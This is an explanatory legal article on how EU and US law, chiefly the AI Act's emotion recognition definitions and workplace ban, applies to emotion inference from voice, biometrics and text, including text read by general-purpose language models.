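# How the law regulates machine inference of emotions, and whether it covers text read by general-purpose language models

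## How machines infer emotions and what the law can regulate

In emotion inference, software produces a label, score or statement about what an identifiable person feels. The software may use the person's face, voice, heartbeat, typing rhythm or written words. Call centres use it to follow conversations, and recruiters use it to assess candidates on video. MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025) reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned about its use in customer service, smartwatches and language models. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to restrict emotion inference, some by limiting the data the software can use and others by limiting the inferences it can make.

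Several laws treat an emotion score differently depending on the kind of data it came from. Suppose an employer's dashboard shows "frustrated, 0.8" beside the name of a worker on the support team. Software could have produced that score from the sound of her voice on a customer call or from the messages she typed in the company chat. The employer sees the same score either way and can do the same things with it, from offering her a break to holding it against her at her next review.

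### From a recording to a score

Speech emotion recognition starts with a recording, which a computer stores as a series of numbers. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (Li, 2025) calls the next two steps feature extraction and classification.

A feature is a measurable property of the sound, such as pitch, energy (roughly, loudness) or duration. Other features include jitter, the small irregularity in frequency from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and shimmer, the matching irregularity in loudness. None of these concerns the words. Because the values change from moment to moment and utterances differ in length, the software has to summarize them in a list of fixed size. The standard set in *Towards interpretable emotion recognition* (2025) starts with 65 basic measurements and adds 65 more for how each of them changes over time. Statistics such as quantiles and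 extremes then turn every utterance into a list of 6,373 numbers.

The classifier is a program trained on labelled examples. People listen to recorded utterances and mark each one as angry, sad, happy and so on, and training adjusts the program until its answers match theirs as closely as possible. Listeners often disagree, so developers typically need several per recording to reach a consensus, which is one reason Li gives for the high cost of such data. The classifier therefore learns to predict how listeners would label a voice, and researchers dispute how often those labels match what the speaker feels.

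The meaning of the 0.8 depends on the system's design. A system that sorts speech into categories usually divides its confidence among a fixed list of labels, and 0.8 is the share assigned to "frustrated". The score measures confidence rather than the strength of the emotion, so a mildly irritated worker could score higher than a furious one. Other systems place the speaker on continuous scales, mainly valence (from negative to positive) and arousal (from calm to agitated). One argument for the scales, given by Li, is that "hot" and "cold" anger share a label but differ in arousal.

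Newer systems don't use a hand-picked list of features. A neural network learns its own features from the sound during training, so no engineer decides that pitch should count. The recording is still the input, though, so if a law applies only to certain kinds of data, the first question is whether the recording is one of them.

The sequence is much the same for a face. Pirc Musar's *Facial Emotion Recognition* breaks it into finding the face, detecting the expression and assigning the expression to an emotional state. The features are the positions of landmarks such as the eyebrows and the end of the nose and, in video, the changes in those positions. Developers can add other sources of data to improve the result. *TechDispatch on Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), mentions voice, text, health data from sensors and patterns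 of blood flow that software infers from the image.

Measuring body signals usually requires a sensor. *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2023) lists electrical recordings of the heart and brain, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance. It also mentions keyboard typing patterns. In the company chat, a program can therefore use the worker's typing patterns (how long she holds each key, where she pauses and how often she deletes), the content of her messages, or both.

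### From text alone

Software that classifies the emotional tone of text, usually called sentiment analysis, is older than today's chatbots. Traditional sentiment analysis follows the same steps as the voice system, but it uses words instead of pitch and a classifier trained on labelled sentences.

A general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, doesn't need separate feature extraction or a dedicated classifier to infer emotions. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The developer trains the model to continue text from an enormous range of writing, and then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Because people constantly write about their feelings, the model learns a good deal about which words go with which moods, without having to be built for that purpose.

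The employer can therefore paste the afternoon's messages into a chat window and ask how the worker feels, with a score from 0 to 1. The model returns "frustrated, 0.8". It generates the number as the next piece of text, just as it does the word. It has no fixed list of emotions and, unless a developer adds one, no separate calculation of confidence, but its score looks the same on a dashboard as the classifier's.

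Speech can take the same route. In part of Li's work, speech recognition software turns recordings into transcripts, and a language model then reads the transcripts with prompts about emotion. The data began as a voice, but the model that judges the speaker's mood receives only words. (Many general-purpose models now accept sound and images directly, and then the voice itself goes in.)

In these examples somebody asked for the judgement, but often nobody does, at least not at the time. A company may set up its helpdesk software to have the model add a mood to every ticket, so the database holds a label for a worker no manager ever asked about. Or the worker may tell the company's assistant that she has now filed the same request three times, and the assistant replies that this must be exhausting and offers to pass the matter to a person. The assistant produces no score or label, and the company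 stores only the conversation, but the reply suits a frustrated person and would be odd if she were cheerful.

One of the harder questions in the field is whether that last case, the sympathetic reply, should count as an inference at all. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026), which proposes how legislators should define such practices, would count an output that lasts only a moment if it guides an immediate action. It would also treat adapting a reply to an inferred vulnerability as a use of the inference, even if nothing stable remains afterwards. General technical capability would not be enough, so a model that could judge moods would fall outside the definition if nobody had configured or used it to do so. The sympathetic reply is a borderline case under this test, and much would depend on whether the company had designed its assistant to respond to signs of distress or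 the kind words were simply how the model writes.

### Where a rule can take hold

A legislator who wants to restrict the entry on the dashboard can regulate four things: the input data, the conclusion drawn from them, the setting and the parties, and the use of the result. Horiuchi identifies three objects of regulation, namely input, attribution and use, and deals with the setting mostly under use. Keeping the setting separate helps describe existing statutes, since some of them ban an inference in one setting but not in another, regardless of how anyone uses the result.

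Input data are mostly collected data, which a person provides or a device records, such as the call, the messages and the pulse. The mood score is inferred data, which someone derives from other data. A source-bound rule applies only if the inference comes from a stated kind of data, such as biometric or neural data. Its great advantage is that people can tell whether it applies. For example, an inspector can establish whether a system takes in a voice without deciding what an emotion is. Horiuchi accepts this but identifies a drawback, which is that an institution barred from using one source can obtain a comparable score from another. The two versions of the worker's score are an example.

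A source-neutral rule applies to the conclusion, so it covers both versions. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as such a conclusion. Horiuchi would exclude a watch that only reports a pulse of 110, but include one that labels the wearer "anxious" from the same pulse. He would likewise exclude a spelling assistant until someone used its record of a person's writing to profile their depression or personality. The term "mental data" in a law may also mislead by suggesting that the score is a fact about the worker's mind, when it is a guess that she should be free to contest. Horiuchi would therefore regulate the inference without treating it as true.

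Rules about the setting apply only where the person has little power to refuse, such as at work or school. Rules about the parties decide who must comply. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes providers from deployers, and the European Commission's *Article 3* gives the full definitions. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The firm that sells the voice software is a provider and the employer is a deployer. A worker who asks a chatbot at home whether her sister's message sounds angry is neither a provider nor a deployer, because her use is personal.

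With a general-purpose model, one company often supplies the model and another builds a staff-management tool on it. Much then depends on the intended purpose, which the AI Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A seller of voice analytics will normally advertise its emotion scores, but the supplier of a general-purpose model may never mention them. Horiuchi would expand that supplier's duties once it designs, markets or supports emotion inference, or learns of a specific deployment, but would not hold it responsible for the validity of every use its customers invent.

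Rules about use restrict what may be done with a score, but not the scoring itself. For example, Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Such a rule applies whether the system judged a mood or counted late arrivals. It also applies only after the employer has the score and has perhaps formed an opinion of the worker based on it.

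### Four statutes and one worker

Whether the AI Act applies depends mainly on the input data, and its strictest rule also depends on the setting. The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data are personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Because the definition includes behavioural characteristics, the rhythm of the worker's typing may count as biometric data even if the content of her messages does not. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but left these definitions unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

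The Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The wording of the ban, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces, does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban as covering only systems that use it. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, the Commission gives a call centre that tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice recognition as an example of a banned practice, and a system that infers emotions from written text, without biometric data, as an example of what the ban does not cover. The ban therefore applies to an EU employer's use of the voice score but not the chat score.

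The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, covers data about identifiable people, whether collected or inferred. Both versions of the score are personal data because the worker's name stands beside them. Häuselmann and colleagues give an example of data that are not personal. A billboard at Piccadilly Circus in London picked advertisements by the age, gender and mood of the people in front of it, but identified nobody. Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for special category data, such as health data, and forbids processing them unless an exception applies. Emotions are not a special category. Häuselmann and colleagues interpret Article 9 as covering heart rate and skin conductance, as health data, but ordinarily not a voice recording or chat message used only to detect a mood.

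Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which governs how private companies handle biometric data, applies based only on the input. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* limits biometric identifiers to retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It expressly excludes writing samples and does not mention emotions, so the statute does not cover the chat score. It covers the voice score only if the software makes a voiceprint to produce it, and it would apply equally to software that made a voiceprint without inferring her mood.

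California's 2026 workplace law, Assembly Bill 1883, mainly regulates the inference of emotions rather than the type of data used, and it applies only to employment. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) gives the text, which forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees for recognising, or "making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". A surveillance tool is any system that collects employees' communications, biometrics or behaviour, so the ban covers software that scores a worker's chat messages as well as software that scores her calls. The bill sets no starting date, so by California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It binds the employer and places no duty on the company that built the model.

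## What counts as an emotion and as biometric data in the EU AI Act

The software that labelled the worker "frustrated, 0.8" is an emotion recognition system under Article 3(39) of the AI Act if frustration is an emotion and the software used biometric data to detect it. Article 3(34) defines biometric data, but no article defines an emotion.

Lawyers look for the missing definition in the Act's recitals, the numbered explanations in its preamble, which help to interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. They also use the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain the bans in Article 5. The Commission approved the text on 4 February 2025 and formally adopted it that July, according to *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), an entry on the Italian legal website BioDiritto. The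 guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company that follows the guidelines could still be breaking the law.

### Smiles, happiness and fatigue

Recital 18 gives an open list of eleven emotions, including happiness, sadness, anger, contempt, satisfaction and amusement. Frustration isn't on the list, but the European Commission asks for a broad reading in paragraph 247 of the guidelines. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also name frustration as an emotion in an example about software that watches people play video games. The worker's score therefore meets the first condition.

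Under Recital 18, merely detecting "readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", such as a frown, a wave of the hand or a raised voice, is not emotion recognition unless somebody uses them to identify or infer emotions. In paragraph 249, the European Commission gives the example of a television broadcaster that tracks how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. This is not emotion recognition unless the broadcaster also infers an emotion from the smiles, such as happiness.

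The software may measure exactly the same thing in both cases. If it reports that a newsreader smiled fourteen times on Monday and three times on Tuesday, those counts are outside the definition, but adding "less cheerful than yesterday" is inside it. Similarly, a call-centre report of "raised her voice at 14:05" would be outside the definition, but "angry at 14:05" would be inside it.

A vendor could try to avoid the rule by selling software that only counts smiles and leaving the customer to infer the emotion. Recital 18 doesn't make clear whether the software itself has to do the inferring. If it does, the software falls outside the definition even when the broadcaster's manager uses the count to decide that the newsreader is unhappy. But Article 3(39) refers to the system's purpose, and a smile counter that its maker advertises as a measure of staff morale arguably has the purpose of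 inferring emotions, even if a person draws the conclusion.

A vendor also can't avoid the definition of emotion recognition by giving the emotion another name. Under paragraph 248, a system that infers an "angry attitude" from biometric data counts as one that infers anger. In its 2026 draft, the European Commission applies the same idea to police body cameras with software that flags an "aggressive posture" from a person's gait, movements and face to judge whether a fight is likely. The Commission treats this as emotion recognition because the software interprets physical cues to infer anger.

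Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the Act's notion of emotion, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The guidelines add that identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition. But pain, tiredness and anger all show in the face. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that people can mistake signs of pain or fatigue for signs of an emotion. A system could label the same image of a wincing worker "in pain" or "disgusted", and only the second label would trigger the Act's rules on emotion.

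### Mood, stress, boredom and attention

The Act doesn't distinguish moods from emotions, although in ordinary use a mood lasts longer and need not be about anything in particular. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the workplace ban covers mood detection. The European Commission largely answers this in the 2026 draft. It counts a "mood monitor" in a smart watch as emotion recognition because the monitor tells the wearer that she is, for example, sad, curious, happy or bored, even though only she sees the result.

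For moods, it matters more whether the software judges an individual. Under paragraph 267 of the 2025 guidelines, a system that measures the general noise and mood level in a stadium falls outside the ban because it does not infer a particular person's emotions. Under the 2026 draft, a system counts as emotion recognition if it scans individual faces and voices in a concert crowd to find out whether the mood is turning aggressive. Software that reports a weekly "team mood" to an employer could count as emotion recognition or not, depending on whether it first scores each team member.

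Stress is harder to classify because it is partly a bodily state, like fatigue. In discussing the exceptions to the ban in its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission writes that employers may not justify general monitoring of stress levels on health or safety grounds. An exception would be unnecessary if the ban didn't apply, so the Commission must assume that the ban covers software that infers stress from biometric data, though it never explains why stress should count as an emotion.

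The same passage appears inconsistent. Under paragraph 257, a system to detect burnout or depression at work would remain banned, but under paragraph 249, detecting sickness is not emotion recognition, and depression is an illness. The two paragraphs are consistent if the system detects depression by first inferring that the worker is sad or anxious. The Commission's position is less clear for a system that predicts depression directly from the sound of the voice, without first labelling an emotion.

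The Commission consistently treats boredom as an emotion. It considers measuring employees' boredom a banned practice unless a lapse would pose a specific danger, for instance around dangerous machines, and it includes "bored" among the emotions in the smart-watch example.

The Commission probably stretches the concept of emotion furthest when it includes attention, which most people would not call a feeling. Under its guidelines, a school may not use an emotion recognition system to infer students' interest and attention. *Prohibited practices*, a guide to Article 5 from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, likewise gives a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example. A school may, however, track where a student's eyes point during an online exam to catch the use of unauthorised material, because the software then infers no emotion. A car may also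 detect that its driver is losing focus because she is falling asleep, which the 2026 draft treats as a physical state. These examples suggest that, in the call centre, "uninterested" counts as an emotion but "looked away from the screen for ten minutes" does not.

An employer could use the drafting history to argue against so broad a reading. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 extended the definition to "emotions, thoughts, states of mind or intentions", and attention and stress are plainly states of mind. The final Act includes only "emotions or intentions", so a court could conclude that lawmakers considered the wider wording and rejected it. The Commission can answer that the recital's list is open and already includes satisfaction and amusement, which are no stronger than boredom. That answer is persuasive for boredom but less so for attention.

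### Intentions

The definition in Article 3(39) covers emotions and intentions, but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that the ban therefore seems to leave out predictions of intentions, such as when an employer uses software that watches faces in video meetings to predict who is about to resign. It also observes that an emotion is a reaction to a situation, while an intention concerns the future, and that the examples in Recital 18 are all emotions.

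The European Commission takes the opposite view but gives little argument for it. Paragraph 245 describes the ban as covering systems that identify or infer "emotions or intentions". The Commission's closest example is software that infers from a student's voice or gestures that he is furious and about to become violent, but inferring the fury alone would be enough to bring the software under the ban. The Bundesnetzagentur repeats the Commission's reading, and the Dutch data protection authority also includes intentions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

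The wording of the article supports the Forum's reading, but the Forum is wrong to claim that Recital 44, which gives the reasons for the ban, doesn't mention intentions. The recital mentions them in a sentence about the risk of discrimination and intrusion, though its sentence on what the law should prohibit refers only to a person's "emotional state". The narrower reading, which excludes intentions, seems better because a ban that carries heavy fines shouldn't be widened by adding a word that lawmakers left out.

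Software that predicts from employees' faces whether they will resign will often do so by inferring that they are unhappy, and the ban applies to that inference. If the software infers only an intention, it is still an emotion recognition system under Article 3(39), and the Act's rules for high-risk systems can apply to it.

### Biometric data that identify nobody

The AI Act and the GDPR define biometric data in almost the same words, but Article 4(14) of the GDPR covers only data "which allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person. Article 3(34) of the AI Act omits that phrase. Both definitions give facial images and fingerprint data as examples.

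The omission matters for inferring emotions. Voice software may need only the pitch, loudness and speed of a few seconds of speech to judge that the worker is frustrated, and those measurements may be far too common to pick her out from a thousand colleagues. If so, they are not biometric data under the GDPR, but they are under the AI Act, because they come from technical processing of her voice and the employer knows whose voice it is. The European Commission likewise says that when a call centre analyses its customers' voices, it does not matter whether the system is meant to identify them.

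The data must still be linked to a person, because both laws define biometric data as a kind of personal data. The features themselves don't have to reveal who the person is if something else, such as a login or a name on a rota, connects them to her. The Piccadilly Circus billboard identified nobody, so its owner would have a good argument that the billboard used no biometric data under either law.

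In a 2022 case, the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop using software to analyse emotions in recorded calls. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not as biometric data under the GDPR. The same data would almost certainly be biometric under the AI Act's definition.

The Forum objects that the Commission has ignored Recital 14, under which biometric data in the AI Act should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR's concept. If that means the data must make it possible to identify a person, many systems that judge emotions from a face or voice would fall outside the definition because they cannot identify anyone, and the workplace ban would lose much of its effect.

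The drafting history is the most persuasive of three arguments against the objection. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 included unique identification in its definition of biometric data, so an emotion system that couldn't identify people might not have been covered. In 2023 Parliament kept the GDPR's definition and added a new term, "biometric-based data", for data that come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural signals, whether or not they identify anyone. It then defined emotion recognition using both terms. The final Act drops "biometric-based data" but also removes identification from the definition of biometric data, so that one term covers what Parliament's two did. It would be strange if a recital restored the identification requirement after lawmakers had removed it from the definition.

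Recital 14 also mentions recognising emotions, alongside identifying and categorising people, as something biometric data can allow. The European Commission relies on the recital in its 2026 draft to explain why the Act's definition is wider than the GDPR's. The Court of Justice also held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions, so the Commission's reading looks secure on this point.

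### The missing condition in the ban

Article 5(1)(f) bans "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" at work and in education. It does not use the defined term "emotion recognition system" or mention biometric data, so on its own it would cover the worker's chat score as well as her voice score.

The European Commission acknowledges the difference in wording in paragraph 244, then reads the biometric condition into the ban in paragraph 245. It argues that, for consistency, the ban should have a similar scope to the provisions on emotion recognition systems in Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, and Article 50, which requires deployers to tell people that such a system is operating. Both apply to emotion recognition systems as Article 3(39) defines them. The Commission therefore concludes in paragraph 265 that systems which infer emotions or sentiments without biometric data are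 outside the ban.

The Act's structure also supports this argument in a way the Commission does not spell out. The Act seems to ban emotion recognition in the two most sensitive settings and impose high-risk duties on the rest. If the ban also covered text, a system that scored employees' messages would be illegal, but a shop could use the same system on customers' emails without facing any of the Act's special rules on emotion recognition. A text system exempt from the ban under the medical exception would also fall outside the high-risk category for emotion recognition. Lawmakers may ban something at work and leave it alone elsewhere, but one would expect some sign that they meant to.

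Recital 44 also supports the Commission's reading, because its warning about discrimination and intrusion refers to systems that infer emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". The practical consequences support it too, because without a biometric condition the ban might cover an email assistant that warns an employee that her manager sounds annoyed, and it would raise doubts about the legality of almost every general-purpose model used in an office.

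The case against the Commission's reading starts with the drafting of Article 5. The emotion ban doesn't use the Act's defined term, "emotion recognition system". The next point, Article 5(1)(g), bans certain systems that categorise people "based on their biometric data", even though the definition of a biometric categorisation system already contains that condition. If lawmakers repeated the condition where it was unnecessary, its absence from the emotion ban looks deliberate. But negotiators may simply have assembled the list of bans from different texts without making the wording consistent.

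The ban's drafting history fits either explanation. The 2021 proposal contained no such ban. In a joint opinion that year, the EU's data protection authorities called for a ban on using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person", the exact phrase now in Article 5(1)(f). Parliament added a ban in its 2023 position, also without a biometric condition, although its definition of emotion recognition had one. But the accompanying recital mentioned facial expressions, movements, pulse frequency and voice, so Parliament apparently had bodily signals in mind, even though it didn't limit the ban to them.

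Recital 44 also gives the Commission less support than it first appears to. It mentions biometric data in a sentence describing a risk, but the sentence that calls for the ban covers systems meant "to detect the emotional state of individuals" in situations related to work and education, without limiting them to biometric data. The recital's two reasons are the weak scientific basis of emotion inference and the imbalance of power between the parties. Both also apply to text, since people vary in how they write about their feelings as well as in how they show them, and a worker has no more power over an employer who scores her messages than over one who scores her voice. One can reply that biometric inference is more intrusive because a person chooses her words but has less control over her pulse or the tremor in her voice. The recital calls these systems intrusive, but it doesn't compare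 biometric inference with inference from text.

The Commission's example is narrower than the rule it is supposed to illustrate. Paragraph 251 describes software that infers emotions from written text "to define the style or the tone of a certain article". An editor who uses it learns something about the article, while an employer who infers from the chat log that a named worker is bitter learns, or thinks he learns, something about her. It is easy to agree that a ban on inferring "emotions of a natural person" should not cover the editor's software without accepting that the employer's should be exempt too. Paragraph 265 is broad enough to exclude both from the ban, but it gives no further reasons.

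The Commission itself uses the term "emotion recognition systems" inconsistently. Paragraph 250 restricts it to systems that use biometric data, but paragraph 266 refers to emotion recognition systems aimed at customers "whether based on biometric data or not".

Readers also differ on how much of the definition in Article 3(39) applies to the ban. The Commission applies all of it, so the ban covers inferring intentions as well as emotions, but only from biometric data. A strictly literal reader would apply none of it, and the ban would then cover only emotions, inferred from any kind of data. The Future of Privacy Forum tentatively follows the literal wording in excluding intentions but accepts the Commission's limit to biometric data, which produces the narrowest ban of the three. That combination is possible, but it needs a reason why the definition should apply to the data a system uses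 and not to what it infers.

The Commission has kept to its position since 2025. The 2026 draft widens the text example to "typed text (content, sentiment analyses or stylometry)" (stylometry is the statistical study of a writer's style), but the purpose in the example is still to find an article's tone. In its transparency guidelines of 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) writes that all emotion recognition systems are high-risk unless Article 5(1)(f) prohibits them, which assumes that the ban and the definition are consistent. The Bundesnetzagentur also repeats the biometric limit. The 2026 amendments to the Act didn't settle the matter, since Horiuchi takes them into account and still finds no biometric qualifier in Article 5(1)(f).

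*Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026), a technical paper on predicting the next emotion in a dialogue, describes the Act as not "categorically" covering inference from text alone, which most of the paper's experiments involve. It still recommends telling people when such a system monitors them.

For now, an employer who scores emotion using only the words in a chat can cite the Commission and at least one national regulator in its defence. That support is useful in practice but does not rule out liability. The Court of Justice normally considers a provision's wording, context and purpose together. Here the wording supports the worker's position, the context supports the Commission's, and the purpose can support either. A national court deciding such a case could refer the question to the Court of Justice, which could plausibly rule either way.

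### Typing, transcripts, emoji and handwriting

If the European Commission is right about the ban, the ban's reach depends on where biometric data end and text begins. Typing is the clearest example, because the Commission confirms in paragraph 251 that its rhythm is biometric and its content isn't. This follows from the Commission's description of behavioural biometrics as distinctive movements, gestures and motor skills, with their timings and pressures. How long a worker holds down a key is part of such a movement, but the hour at which she sends a message is part of one only in a very stretched sense, if at all.

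Many workplace tools could record both the words people type and the timing of their keystrokes. A program that mostly reads the words but raises its frustration score after bursts of fast typing relies partly on biometric data. The definition of an emotion recognition system doesn't require biometric data to be the only or main input. A vendor who wants to stay outside the definition would do best not to collect keystroke timings.

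A call transcribed by software is harder to classify. Voice is on the Commission's list of behavioural biometrics, and the transcript results from technical processing of a voice. But speech recognition discards the pitch, loudness and rhythm and keeps the words. A model that receives only a plain transcript would give the same mood score if a colleague had read the same words aloud, so the score depends on what the worker said and not on any characteristic of her voice. Under the Commission's approach, a plain transcript should therefore count as text, although the guidelines' examples don't include one.

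The answer changes if the transcript describes how the speaker sounded, for example if software adds notes such as "sighs" or "raises her voice", or marks long pauses. Noting a raised voice is not itself emotion recognition under Recital 18, but using the note to conclude that she is angry would be. The language model would receive only words, but its conclusion would still rest on her voice, which another program had processed. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it similarly unclear whether the ban covers meeting software that can infer emotions as a secondary function but is mainly used for transcription.

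Models that process sound directly need no transcript. *The Model Hears You* (2025), a study of these audio models, finds that they can still detect emotions in workplaces the AI Act may cover, despite some safeguards, and that suppliers may struggle to prevent this. Suppose a company replaces a tool that scores call transcripts with one that processes the audio. The manager asks the same question and gets the same kind of score, but the input now includes the worker's voice. It may be impossible to tell whether the model relied on her tone or only on her words. A regulator would find it simpler to treat the whole recording as the basis of the score, and the employer would then have to show otherwise.

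Emoji look like facial expressions but are a form of text. A person who types an angry face has selected a character, which gives software no information about her own face. But software has to measure her face to make an animated character copy her expressions through the phone's camera. If a program then inferred her mood from those measurements, it would be using biometric data, even if the character looked like a cartoon.

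Handwriting can be both text and biometric data. The Commission lists signatures among behavioural biometrics, and a tablet that records the speed and pressure of the pen captures that kind of movement. Software that judged a writer's mood from those movements would use biometric data. A scanned letter does not directly record speed, but the slant and shape of the strokes still come from the movement of a hand, so software that analysed them would probably use biometric data too. If the software only converts the letter into typed words and a language model judges those, the case is the same as for the plain transcript.

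Stylometry, the analysis of writing style, is the hardest case for the Commission's distinction. People have habits of vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length, which investigators sometimes use to identify the author of an anonymous text. These habits are behaviour in the ordinary sense, and Article 3(34) refers to "behavioural characteristics" without mentioning movement. A worker could therefore argue that software produces biometric data when it analyses the style of her typed messages, and that her case doesn't depend on the absence of the words "biometric data" from Article 5(1)(f). The examples in Article 3(34), faces and fingerprints, weaken her argument, and the European Commission's 2026 draft treats stylometry as analysis of text. But the draft's example again concerns the tone of an article, and the Commission doesn't explain why physical typing habits should count as behaviour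 if habits of phrasing don't.

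## The EU ban at work and in education

If an employer's software infers a worker's frustration from her voice, it is an emotion recognition system, but that alone doesn't make it illegal. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, its ban covers only cases that meet all four of these conditions: someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system; the system infers emotions; it does so at work or in education; and its purpose is neither medical nor safety-related.

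Many of the guidelines' hardest examples depend on whose emotions the software infers in a given setting, and whether that person is there to work, study or buy something. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a labour-law analysis, nevertheless finds little to dispute in the words "use" and "workplace".

### Why lawmakers chose these two settings

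One of the two reasons Recital 44 gives for the ban is doubt about the science. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person doesn't always show an emotion the same way. The recital lists the main shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, but doesn't define them. Roughly, they mean that the software may give different answers for the same feeling, link a sign to one emotion when it has several possible causes (a frown can mean anger, concentration or a headache), and fail with people unlike those in its training data.

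The other reason is unequal power. A worker depends on her employer for income and a student depends on a school for marks, so neither can easily refuse. Mistakes also harm them more. An employer who wrongly believes that a worker is hostile can deny her a promotion, while a shop that wrongly believes a customer is bored will probably show him a different advertisement.

The scientific doubts about emotion recognition apply in shops too, so the imbalance of power at work and in education must explain why the ban is limited to those settings. The doubts also make the ban's exceptions harder to justify. If software can't reliably recognise stress, an alarm that depends on it may miss a worker in danger or stop her machine unnecessarily. The European Commission accepts that emotion recognition has benefits in safety and medical care, but an employer who relies on an exception will presumably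 need some evidence that the software works for that purpose.

### Sellers, suppliers and users

"Placing on the market" means first making a system available in the EU as part of a business, whether for money or free of charge. Offering access online counts. "Putting into service" also covers an employer who builds a system for in-house use. The European Commission interprets "use" even more broadly, to include building the system into other software and misusing it in ways its supplier couldn't have foreseen. An employer can therefore break the law by using a tool to recognize emotions at work, even if the tool's terms forbid it. The company is responsible as the deployer, and a team leader who reads the tool's dashboard on its behalf is not a separate deployer.

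A firm that sells software for scoring employees' moods from their voices also breaks the ban. It is less clear whether the supplier of a general-purpose model that accepts audio does. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that the ban covers placing a system on the market if the technology is "capable of inferring emotions". Taken literally, that could include almost any audio model sold to businesses.

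In the main text of the guidelines, the European Commission takes a milder position. It recognises that the supplier may not know where a customer will use the function or whether an exception applies. The supplier can then exclude the banned use in its terms and explain the limits in its instructions. If the supplier learns from a report or from checks on its own platform that a particular customer is misusing the system, the Commission expects it to act, but not to monitor everything its customers do. This seems the better reading, because a system's ability to infer emotions does not show whether anyone will use it for that at work.

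### Where work begins

The guidelines define a workplace as any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for an employer or for an organisation they belong to. It can be a warehouse, a shop, a car or a video call. The ban protects people whatever their status, including contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. For example, if a volunteer answers a charity's helpline from her kitchen, the kitchen counts as a workplace.

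The ban also protects job candidates and people on probation. Recital 44 supports this by referring to situations "related to" the workplace, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the phrase leaves its outer limit open. The question may come up most often in recruitment. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes strong growth in the use of AI to select staff, including video interviews by virtual recruiters. It treats recruitment systems as high-risk, so companies may use them if they meet the Act's requirements. A virtual recruiter that assesses what a candidate says about her experience could therefore be legal. If it also rates her enthusiasm from her face or voice, the ban applies to that function, even if a person makes the final decision.

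### Two voices on one call

The workplace ban applies only when the person whose emotions the software infers is there as a worker. A call centre may therefore analyse its customers' voices for anger or impatience, for example to help staff cope with difficult callers, but it may not analyse its staff for the same emotions. A doctor may likewise use emotion recognition while examining a patient, although the surgery is the doctor's workplace.

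However, both voices are on the same recording, and some systems will process both. The guidelines allow a supermarket to use cameras to detect suspicious customers if it tracks no employees and has sufficient safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this treatment superficial, but the guidelines go further in paragraph 270, where the European Commission accepts that a system watching for aggression at a football stadium can't completely avoid picking up the security staff. The Commission considers such a system outside the ban because its main aim is not to assess employees, provided that the operator takes precautions and makes sure the staff suffer no disadvantage.

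By analogy, call-centre software that incidentally processes a worker's voice could be legal if it discards the result. If a manager can look up the worker's frustration score, the company will struggle to argue that it analysed staff only incidentally.

The company could also rank its workers by how angry their customers sounded. The software would infer only the customers' emotions, so the ban apparently wouldn't apply, even though the ranking could affect a worker's pay as much as a score based on her own voice. The guidelines don't discuss this use.

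### Training that stays away from HR

The guidelines let a call centre use emotion recognition on its staff for personal training if the results don't reach the people responsible for HR and can't affect anyone's assessment, promotion or working relationship. For example, a worker could practise difficult calls with software that alerts her when she sounds impatient. The guidelines also let a school use emotion recognition in role-play for trainee actors or teachers if the results can't influence their evaluation or certificate.

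Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training. The European Commission seems to base its exception on the purpose of the ban, since an employer who never learns the result can't hold it against anyone. But the employer can still require the training, and the software still infers the worker's emotions at work. A court that followed the wording could reject the exception.

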